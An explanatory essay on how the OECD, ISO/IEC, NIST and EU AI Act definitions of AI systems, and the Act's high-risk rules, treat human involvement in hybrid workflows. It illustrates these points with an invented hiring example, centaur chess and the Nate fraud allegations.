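# How legal definitions of AI systems treat work shared between people and machines

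## Work shared between people and AI, and why the law has to classify it

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate software, but software rarely makes an important decision alone. For example, a program may score a loan application before a bank clerk signs the letter, or mark a shadow on a scan before a radiologist writes the report. Lawmakers who want to regulate such decisions have to say whether their rules apply to the program or to the process around it, and what difference the clerk or the radiologist makes.

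The answer can affect the legal duties of organisations that use the software. Suppose a firm uses a program to make decisions about people, then adds an employee who approves each output before it takes effect. Under some laws, the firm's duties stay the same. Under others, many of them no longer apply, provided that the employee's review is more than a formality. Some laws require the firm to have such an employee.

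Firms respond to these differences. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) surveys how existing law already puts people into automated decisions or keeps them out. One way is what the paper calls regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm saves money by adding a person because the costly duties fall only on software that works alone. Liability rules can also encourage firms to add a person if they place the blame on whoever acted last. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies and writers now use the phrase "human in the loop" as vague reassurance, much as "greenwashing" makes a product's environmental record look better than it is. The paper is a polemic and doesn't count how often this happens, but the incentive it describes is clear enough from the wording of the laws.

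### A hiring process in two versions

The phrase "a person was involved" can cover many kinds of involvement. In an invented example, a firm advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications. Software reads them and scores each one from 0 to 100.

In version A, a recruiter opens the 100 applications with the highest scores, spends about a minute on each and invites 40 people to an interview. The firm rejects the other 900 applicants without anyone reading their applications.

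In version B, the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications and records a grade for each one before seeing its score. The recruiter then decides whom to invite.

Version A takes the recruiter about an hour and forty minutes. Version B takes more than 80 hours, or two working weeks, even at five minutes per application. A firm that bought the software to save time will tend to prefer version A.

Version A is also harder to describe than it looks, because whether a person made "the decision" depends on which decision one means. The recruiter turns down 60 of the 100 people on the shortlist, so those outcomes involve some human judgement. The score and the cut-off alone ruled out the other 900. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an elevator. If the task is to move the car up and down, no human has taken part since the elevator operators left. If the task includes choosing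 the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. Anyone drafting a rule about human involvement has to decide what the task includes, and drafters often do so without noticing.

### The basic terms

An AI system is, roughly, software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, though the wording differs from law to law. A hybrid workflow is a process in which software and at least one person contribute to a result. Both versions of the hiring process are hybrid workflows, and so is translation in which a person corrects a machine's draft.

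A human in the loop is a person who must act before the software's output takes effect. For example, a customer-service program might propose refunds that go out only when an employee clicks "approve". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this employee to a gate, because the process produces nothing without the click. If the refund instead went out after an hour unless the employee stopped it, the employee would be a switch, able to change the course of a process that otherwise runs by itself. That position is usually called "on the loop". The two arrangements can look almost identical on a screen, but when the employee is away, refunds wait in the first and go out in the second.

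Crootof and colleagues use the phrase more broadly. They count anyone who takes part in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including a person who only has the power to intervene. They deliberately do not require that the person be effective in that role, because they wanted their definition to cover the many laws that put people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do anything useful there.

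Rubber-stamping means approving the software's output without examining it. A clerk who clears 400 fraud alerts in an hour, always following the software's recommendation, spends nine seconds on each and is almost certainly rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes prior approval as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. The opposite of rubber-stamping is meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. A reviewer can lack any of these and still appear on the organisation chart. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing what reviewers can actually do before relying on them.

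Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. For example, a doctor sees a lump on a scan but concludes that it is nothing because the software reported the scan as clear. Unlike the clerk with the fraud alerts, this doctor looked at the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of the error in older automated systems: people miss problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. Version B guards against automation bias by having the recruiter write down a grade before seeing the score, so the grade cannot come from the score.

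In a centaur arrangement, a person and software work together on one task, and the person has the final say. For example, an architect has a program generate floor plans, then reworks the promising ones and chooses among them.

The idea comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, proposed that people play with computers instead of against them, a format he called "Advanced Chess". In a 1998 match in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC running a chess program. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls beating Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With the computers the match ended 3–3, because the machines took over the tactical calculation at which he had been better. Chess players were using the word "centaur" by December 2001, according to an online discussion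 from that month quoted in O'Toole's (2026) *centaur / reverse centaur*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Some writers credit Kasparov with coining the word, but nobody on the list had confirmed that.

The high point came in 2005, in an online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams of humans with machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs with three computers and a good method for using them. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, and this changes what the human partner is worth. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two measures that are easy to confuse. Write P(H) for how well the person does alone, P(A) for the software alone and P(H+A) for the two together. Then

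- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recruiter alone judges 60 applicants in 100 correctly, the software alone 80, and the recruiter with the software 75. Augmentation is +15 because the recruiter does better with the software than without it, but synergy is −5 because the two together do worse than the software alone. When the software is much better than a person at a given choice, a person who overrides it has few chances to improve the result and many to make it worse, though that person may still add something by choosing the tool or setting its goal.

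A law requiring a person may still be useful in such cases, because catching errors is only one reason for having one. Crootof and colleagues list several others, including giving reasons for the decision, answering for it afterwards, treating the applicant with a respect that a program cannot offer, and slowing the process down. These jobs call for different people with different powers, so a law that requires "human involvement" without naming the job gives a firm little idea of whom to hire.

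### Five places where a rule can take account of the person

A person in the workflow can affect a firm's duties at five different points in a law.

1. The definition of the system. Lawmakers can define the software they regulate so that a program counts only if it replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in it. If the person's part is large enough, the software is then outside the law altogether.
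2. The risk class. Some laws sort software by the harm it could do and put the heavy duties on the upper classes only. If the sorting goes by what the software is for, the person makes no difference. If it goes by how far the software influences the outcome, the person may.
3. A trigger such as "solely automated". The software is within the law, but a particular duty begins only when no person takes part in the decision, or none who matters.
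4. An exception for human review. The duty applies from the start, and the firm escapes it by having someone review the output in the way the law prescribes.
5. A duty to provide human oversight. Here the person relieves the firm of nothing. The firm breaks the law if the person is missing.

A trigger and an exception can lead to the same result, but the burden of proof usually falls on different parties. When a duty depends on a trigger, the person complaining generally has to show that the decision was automated, which is difficult from outside the firm. A firm that relies on an exception generally has to show that its review qualified, so it needs records. Drafters also tend to spell out an exception in more detail, with conditions on the reviewer's training or authority, whereas a trigger that uses the word "solely" leaves regulators and courts to decide how much human involvement is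 enough to avoid the duty.

The same employee can count at one of these points and be irrelevant at another, sometimes within a single law. The EU's AI Act is an example. In May 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems are "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect a system's class, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. Yet the Act requires human oversight of systems in that class.

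A firm also cannot assume that an employee who satisfies one kind of rule will satisfy another. Baum and Laux argue that a rule against "solely automated" decisions, on its wording, requires a gate, while a rule on oversight requires a switch. An employee who clicks "approve" 400 times an hour is a gate but oversees nothing. A supervisor who watches the system's results and can halt it may oversee it well, even though most decisions go out without human involvement. One person may hold both roles but would then be checking a process they are part of, so Baum and Laux recommend a separate overseer further from the daily work. They base their reading of the two European provisions on the text and the structure of the process, but regulators do not read "solely" quite so literally.

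### Statutes, regulations, guidance and standards

How strongly each of these rules binds a firm depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, a regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under powers a statute gives it, and it also has the force of law. In the European Union, a regulation such as the AI Act is itself legislation, usually adopted by the European Parliament and the Council, and it applies directly in every member state.

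Guidance is a text in which an authority explains how it interprets the law or plans to use its powers. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, distinguished agency rules, which have the force of law, from general statements of policy, which do not bind anyone. In practice, firms follow guidance even when it is not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. Calling guidance non-binding also does not always prevent a court from reviewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes a case about air-pollution monitoring in which the US Environmental Protection Agency had called its guidance non-binding, but the federal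 appeals court in Washington reviewed it because it required state authorities to change the terms of companies' permits.

A technical standard is a document in which a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out agreed definitions or methods. Following one is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) refers to standards that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose. A high-risk system that conforms to one of these counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

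## What counts as an AI system: the OECD, ISO, NIST and EU definitions

A law's duties usually don't apply to software outside its definition of an AI system, however little users check that software. Most current definitions derive from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives".

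Three other bodies then wrote their own definitions. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published theirs in the standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and credited both the OECD and ISO/IEC as its models. By 2024 the OECD had rewritten its definition, and the European Union closely followed the new wording in Article 3(1) of its AI Act that year.

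| Text | Objectives | Independence from people | How the system reaches an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "varying levels of autonomy" | makes it |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | "human-defined objectives" | "varying levels of automation" (in a note) | generates it |
| NIST, 2023 | "a given set of objectives" | "varying levels of autonomy" | generates it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | infers how to generate it |
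| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "varying levels of autonomy" | infers how to generate it |

The OECD changed its definition on 8 November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It revised the recommendation again in May 2024 but did not change the definition. The 2022 edition of the ISO/IEC standard is still the published one, although ISO/IEC have registered an amendment as work in progress.

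### Objectives that people define

"Human-defined" is the only phrase in the table that mentions people outright, and it refers to whoever gives the system its goal, not to the person who checks the result. In the hiring process from the previous section, a firm might instruct its software to find applicants who resemble its most successful staff. That objective is human-defined both in version A, where the recruiter opens 100 applications, and in version B, where the recruiter reads all 1,000.

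The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits some AI systems badly, as examples in the OECD's *What is AI?* show. A developer who writes a formula for the software to maximise has defined its objective. A developer who gives a driving system the rule "stop at a red light" has a purpose in mind, such as avoiding accidents, but does not state it in the program. The developer of a large language model trains it to imitate human writing and may not know what objectives are implicit in the training data. Some recommendation software learns its users' preferences only as they respond to it. The OECD still holds that every system's objectives originate with a person, but since 2023 its definition has not required that a person define them.

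The ISO/IEC definition keeps the phrase "human-defined", as does the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which borrowed the OECD's original wording. A firm would struggle to escape either definition by arguing that no human defined its system's objectives, because someone nearly always chose what the software was for.

### Two meanings of autonomy

The OECD defines "autonomy" as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. By this definition, almost any software that scores job applications has some autonomy.

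ISO/IEC reserve the word "autonomous" for a much rarer kind of system, one that can change its own goal or the field in which it is meant to work "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that works under such control is "heteronomous", and software that works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". Hiring software that rejects 900 people overnight with nobody watching is therefore automated but not autonomous. It would become autonomous if it could start ranking the firm's existing employees for dismissal without being prompted.

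The difference could matter in a contract that forbids a supplier to use "autonomous systems". The ban would cover a great deal of ordinary software under the OECD's meaning of the term, but hardly anything under ISO/IEC's.

The ISO/IEC standard also has a scale of automation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, lists its six steps. The hiring examples below are invented.

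| Step | Who controls what | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | The recruiter types grades into a form, which stores them |
| Assistance | The system assists the operator | Version B |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, and an external agent keeps control of the system | Version A |
| Conditional automation | The system does a specific job continuously, and an external agent stands ready to take over | The software invites and rejects applicants, and a recruiter steps in when it reports a problem |
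| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention | The software fills warehouse jobs alone, and people fill the rest |
| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention | The software fills every job |

Autonomy in ISO/IEC's strict sense lies above full automation, at the top of the scale.

None of the definitions in this section ties a legal duty to a step on this scale. ISO/IEC wrote the standard to standardize terminology, and other standards bodies use it that way. For example, an entry in the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, refers to the scale when explaining how much outside control an automated system needs. Regulators of self-driving cars attach duties to levels of automation, but they use a separate scale made for vehicles.

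The ISO/IEC scale would also be difficult to turn into law. Its steps overlap. Version A counts as partial automation because the recruiter controls the shortlist, but the software also disposes of 900 applications without anyone stepping in, which sounds like high automation. The same scoring software falls at different steps in versions A and B, so the scale classifies ways of working more than products. The "external agent" also need not be a person. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* points out that a simple rule-based program can supervise an AI system too, so a system could be low on the scale without any human supervision.

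### The European Commission's test for autonomy

The OECD's revised text states in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy, but it sets no minimum. The AI Act includes autonomy in the definition itself. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", so software with no independence at all cannot be an AI system under EU law.

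The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission adopted on 29 July 2025, explain where that minimum lies. Like the Commission's separate draft guidelines on high-risk systems, they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

The Commission describes a range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. It calls autonomy a necessary condition for an AI system, but this excludes only systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". Any system with a "reasonable degree" of independence meets the condition.

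In practice, software has some independence if it works out its output itself, and none if a person controls that output by hand or specifies exactly what it will be. The Commission's main example is a system that needs someone to enter data manually and then generates an output on its own. A nurse might type in a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, for instance, and the software might then estimate the risk of infection. Because the software produces the estimate, it has some independence and meets the condition, even though the nurse entered every number. The Commission treats an expert system, a program that reasons from knowledge that human specialists have written down, the same way if it turns a person's inputs into a recommendation.

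Very little software fails the autonomy test. The online form that stores a recruiter's grades would fail, because the recruiter specifies everything in it. But even a pocket calculator arguably passes, because the person pressing the keys does not know the answer in advance. The Commission says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and inference does most to distinguish AI from other software.

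The Commission asks how the developer designed the system, so a cautious user cannot take it outside the definition in Article 3(1). If a hospital tells its doctors to check every infection estimate against their own examination, the software still generates the estimate by itself, and its status does not change. Indirect human involvement, such as supervising a process through automated controls, does not exclude a system either.

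Once a system meets the definition, its degree of autonomy becomes relevant again. The Commission says that providers should consider it when designing human oversight, particularly in the Act's high-risk areas. In those areas, it affects how much supervision the provider has to build in.

### Exclusions that depend on the technique

Recital 12 also excludes software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The "natural persons" are the people who wrote the rules, so the exclusion does not depend on whether anyone is involved when the software runs.

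Oddly, the definition can exclude software that rejects people without human review and include software whose output a person checks. Suppose a firm programs its website to instantly reject every applicant without a driving licence, and nobody reviews the rejections. The program falls outside the definition because it only carries out a rule that a person wrote. If a second firm trains software on its past hiring records to score applicants, that software is an AI system, even if a recruiter carefully reviews every score.

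The Commission describes four groups of software that may fall outside the definition because they infer nothing, or infer only "in a narrow manner".

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending how to improve them.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good answer without examining every possibility. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and judges positions by a preset formula.
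- Simple prediction covers estimates that a basic statistical rule could match, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
- Mathematical optimisation includes software that speeds up established calculations. The Commission mentions machine learning that approximates the behaviour of clouds within a physical weather model, and software that shares out a satellite's bandwidth.

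Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, is one of the most famous achievements in AI, but it may fall outside the EU's definition of an AI system because it worked in broadly the same way as the program in the Commission's chess example. The OECD uses Deep Blue to illustrate how a system can reason. Its programmers supplied the rules of chess, but its good moves came largely from its ability to work through future positions.

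The prediction exclusion has a different problem because it depends on performance. The Commission excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this wording would exclude an elaborate neural network that forecast sales no better than a simple average. The Commission probably didn't mean this, since a firm would then benefit from showing that its software performed poorly.

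#### The dispute over regression

The exclusion with the most money at stake concerns regression, a statistical method that lenders and insurers have used for decades. In logistic regression, software learns from past cases how much weight to give each fact about a person, adds the weighted facts together and converts the total into a probability. With invented numbers, a hiring model might calculate

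- s = −4 + 0.5 × (years of experience) + 0.05 × (test mark)
- probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For an applicant with four years of experience and a test mark of 60, s = −4 + 2 + 3 = 1, which gives a probability of about 73%. The firm's staff chose the two facts to use, but the software derived the numbers −4, 0.5 and 0.05 from records of earlier employees.

Software that has learned from data how to achieve an objective appears to use an AI technique under recital 12 of the EU AI Act. But paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines says that systems fall outside the definition if they improve mathematical optimisation, or if they accelerate and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods".

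That sentence has two possible readings. On a narrow reading, it excludes tools that help run a regression faster, but not a hiring model built with regression. The examples that follow it, on weather and satellites, support this reading, because in both, machine learning only speeds up or replaces part of a technical calculation. On a broad reading, it excludes regression itself. The Commission's stated reason supports this reading. These models can infer, it says, but they do not go beyond basic data processing, and long-established use is one sign of this.

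Data Protection Report, Norton Rose Fulbright's legal blog, took the broad reading in its February 2025 review of the draft. It noted that insurers commonly use regression for life and health underwriting, and lenders for credit scoring, where many systems would otherwise be high-risk. If the broad reading is right, a lender could avoid the heaviest duties in the Act by choosing an older method. The sentence was in the draft, and the Commission kept it in the July text.

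The blog argues more broadly that the examples follow no clear logic. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people wrote but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", many of which also use rules that people wrote. For example, the Commission includes early medical expert systems, which are collections of rules from doctors. The blog also finds no clear line between "basic" and "advanced" methods, and warns that authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines.

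The distinction is partly defensible. A program that rejects applicants without a licence does exactly what its author wrote, whereas an expert system may combine hundreds of rules and reach a diagnosis that nobody wrote down for that patient. That difference seems real, but it is one of degree, and it gives little help to a firm whose software has 20 interacting rules. The blog advises starting with what the software is used for, and arguing about whether it counts as AI only if the Act regulates that use.

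Software can fall outside the EU definition because it has long been in use, is simple or follows hand-written rules. These grounds all concern the software, so they don't help a firm that wants to argue that its human reviewers take its software outside the definition.

### When people do the work of the software

The definitions exclude a service in which people do the work by hand, even if the seller calls it AI. US prosecutors have alleged that Nate, a shopping app, was such a service.

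Nate's founder and chief executive, Albert Saniger, marketed the app as a way to buy from any online shop with a single tap. After a customer chose a pair of shoes and pressed "buy", AI was supposed to select the size, fill in the address and payment details and complete the order. Saniger told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", apart from some unusual cases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an April 2025 press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero". The prosecutors say Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. They also say that in late 2021 Saniger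 had engineers build simple bots to handle some orders, though he had told investors that Nate did not use bots.

The prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They say he raised more than $40 million partly on these claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case, described in its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond that allowed him to live in Spain, the legal news service MLex reported in December 2025. By June 2026 the criminal case had not reached trial, and the allegations remain unproven. Pretrial motions were due that September, and the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

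If the allegations are true, the checkout service Nate sold looks like the fully manual end of the Commission's range, because the app passed on an order and a contractor carried out each step. The bots would need to be assessed separately. A bot that only followed a fixed script would probably also fall outside the definition, under the exclusion for rules that people write.

The criminal case does not depend on any of these definitions, because prosecutors have to prove that Saniger deceived investors about how the product worked, whether or not it counts as an AI system. Quinn Emanuel expects the case to be an important test because earlier AI-related cases of this kind ended in settlements or a guilty plea, which left the limits of liability unclear.

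According to the same briefing, Saniger was still saying in 2022 that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for a few tasks, such as checking payment risk and completing unusual purchases. A company benefits from playing down human involvement when it addresses investors, and from exaggerating it when it engages in regulatory arbitrage.

### The hiring software under these definitions

According to the Commission, recruitment software that suggests a candidate for people to evaluate produces a recommendation. If the firm applies the suggestion automatically, it becomes a decision. Article 3(1) lists both as outputs of an AI system, so the recruiter's review changes what the output is called but not whether the software is covered.

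In version A, the software makes decisions about the 900 applicants whose applications nobody opens and recommendations about the other 100. In version B, it makes only recommendations. Assuming the firm trained it on past hiring data using a method more complex than regression, the software is an AI system in both versions under all five definitions. Replacing it with a few hand-written rules could take the firm's process outside the EU definition, but adding a later human review would not, however good the review.

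The firm may have no legal duties even if its system meets the definition. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, and the OECD deliberately left questions of liability to each country. The recruiter's role can still matter under the rules that decide which AI systems are subject to requirements.

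## The EU AI Act: when a human role removes obligations and when it does not

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must use it as instructed, monitor it and assign competent people to the oversight. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Having a person in the workflow therefore relieves a company of these duties mainly if that person's role takes the system out of the high-risk class, which is rarely possible.

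### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as surgical robots, and the AI that keeps those products safe. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone software used in the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. In employment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

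An AI system falls under Annex III if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed there. The intended use is the one described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission considers only this intended use at this stage, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking such as "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters may review, override or add to the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another example is software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels each applicant a low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of that process, but the Commission notes that the label still heavily influences who advances.

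Many entries in Annex III assume that a person makes the decision, such as those covering software that assists judges or officials who examine asylum and visa applications. Because the entry on judicial software already mentions judges, a provider could hardly argue that a judge's involvement takes its product off the list.

The draft is slightly less absolute in its details. Annex III covers systems intended "to make decisions" on matters such as promotion and dismissal. The Commission extends this phrase to cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. This implies that the phrase would not cover software on which managers rely only a little. The gap is small, though, because the same entry also covers software that monitors and evaluates people's performance at work.

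Human control counts for more when the Commission considers changing the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 7 of the Act, the criteria for adding a use include how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, 2026). Good human control could therefore help keep a whole category of software off the list, but it doesn't help the provider of a single product whose use is already listed.

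Recruiters can also do much of this work with a general chatbot, by pasting in 50 CVs and asking for the best ten. Whether the chatbot is then high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. If the provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and easy to foresee. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising encourages them. If the provider has consistently ruled out hiring and a firm uses the chatbot for it anyway, the firm may have changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, that can make the firm the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

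### The four conditions of the filter

The Article 6(3) filter lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does little to shape a decision. Under Recital 53, a system does not "materially influence" a decision if it has no effect on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of that decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

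The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The table follows the European Commission's draft, which reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

| Condition | Can pass the filter | Stays high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Software that sorts school applications by the grade the pupil wants to enter | Software that marks documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
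| (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Software that flags contradictions in finished work | Software that checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Software that compares officials' completed eligibility checks and reports unusual ones | Software that infers criteria from past decisions and uses them to propose a new assessment |
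| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Software that finds the laws and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits claim | Software that recommends how to decide the claim |

Human involvement can help a provider pass the filter, but only as evidence that the software's task is limited. According to the Commission, its type and degree may help to show that the task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software merely improves something a person has already done. A provider cannot pass the filter by adding an instruction that somebody must approve the output.

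The human role hardly matters under condition (a). Software that scans documents, files them in fixed folders or spots exact duplicates leaves the judgement to others. If it also scores or ranks the documents, it makes part of the judgement itself.

Condition (b) requires a person to have finished the activity and reached a result before the software starts. The Commission notes that the legislature chose "improve" and not "review", and that the improvement must leave the rights and the legal and economic position of the people affected unchanged. Software that rewrites an official's refusal letter in plainer language could meet the condition, but software that turns the refusal into an approval could not, even if the official signed the new letter.

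Condition (c) is the only one whose wording mentions human review. Recital 53 gives the example of software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The software might find that a teacher marked one class far more harshly than similar classes in earlier years. This finding can lead the teacher to change the marks, but only after "proper human review". The Commission says that this review must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the finding together with everything that went into the original marks, and the software has to flag the discrepancy and supply information about it.

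This comes close to making the filter depend on how well a person does their work. But the provider has to classify the system before selling it, when no teacher has yet reviewed anything. The provider can design the software and write the instructions to make a proper review possible, but it cannot guarantee that teachers will do one.

For condition (d), the Commission looks at how close the software's task is to the final human decision. Providing general information that an official may consult counts as preparation. Providing a specific evaluation of the case does not, because the evaluation plays "a decisive role" even if the official remains free to reject it.

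### Split systems and profiling

A provider might try to divide a high-risk system into harmless pieces. For example, one program could extract qualifications from CVs, another could convert them into a standard format, and a third could put the applicants whose qualifications best match the advertisement at the top of the recruiter's screen. The provider could call each program procedural, but the Commission would assess the three together because their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same rule to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A component can still pass the filter if it is separable and does not feed or structure outputs that influence the examination of an individual case.

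The filter never exempts a system that profiles people. Such a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, however narrow its task and however carefully people review its output. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour.

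The Commission gives examples of what does and does not count as profiling. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement. Customs software that uses container numbers and transport routes to estimate whether goods break import rules is not profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people. A system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions might otherwise meet condition (c), but it is profiling if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar tool that audits past hiring with anonymised data can qualify for the exemption.

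This exclusion decides most cases that matter to individuals, because software that scores, ranks or rates people nearly always profiles them. The filter therefore mainly exempts software that handles documents, appointments and past records. In recruitment, the Commission would exempt programs that confirm a lawyer's bar membership, schedule interviews or send a personalised email acknowledging each application.

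### Providers who assess themselves

The provider decides whether its system passes the filter. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, but it does not need anyone's approval. If it concludes that the system passes, the duties in the Act's high-risk chapter, including human oversight, do not apply to the provider or any deployer.

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, is among the critics who object that the Act relies too heavily on companies to certify themselves. Providers have an incentive to conclude that their products are not high-risk, because they then have to write an assessment and fill in a register instead of taking on years of documentation, testing and monitoring. The applicants or claimants whom a mistake would affect have no part in the decision.

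The objection is more serious because the condition that a task be "preparatory" is vague. In its draft, the Commission uses the word in two ways. It describes pre-application screening as one of the "preparatory steps" of recruitment, which the high-risk use covers, but also says that software that describes applications without judging them may perform an exempt "preparatory task".

Two of the draft's recruitment examples show how little can separate an exempt program from a high-risk one. A program that organises the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search is exempt. A program is high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches job sites and the agency's own CV database, and returns a shortlist of matching people. In both cases a recruiter enters criteria and gets a list of candidates. The second program does more of the selecting, but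 a provider with a product somewhere between the two could describe it as either kind. The draft also calls the exempt database a "narrow procedural" task while citing the provision on preparatory tasks.

The European Commission points to the safeguards around the filter. Its draft requires the written assessment to explain the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must hand over the assessment if a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, asks for it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages deployers to check before they buy. The authority can re-examine the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

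These safeguards mostly work after the system is on sale, and only if an authority has the staff and a reason to check. Under Article 49, providers of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control sign up in a section of the register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The people these systems are used on are among those with the most to lose from a wrong classification.

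Even without the filter, the Act would let providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance without an outside body in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all but biometrics. When a provider wrongly uses the filter, duties such as testing and oversight go unmet. The strongest reply to the critics is that providers cannot use the filter for systems that profile people, which removes their discretion over most software that rates people. But the provider is also the first to judge whether its system profiles. Self-assessment is most troubling for software that selects or arranges information about people without openly rating them.

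### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament voted on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU published the law on 24 July.

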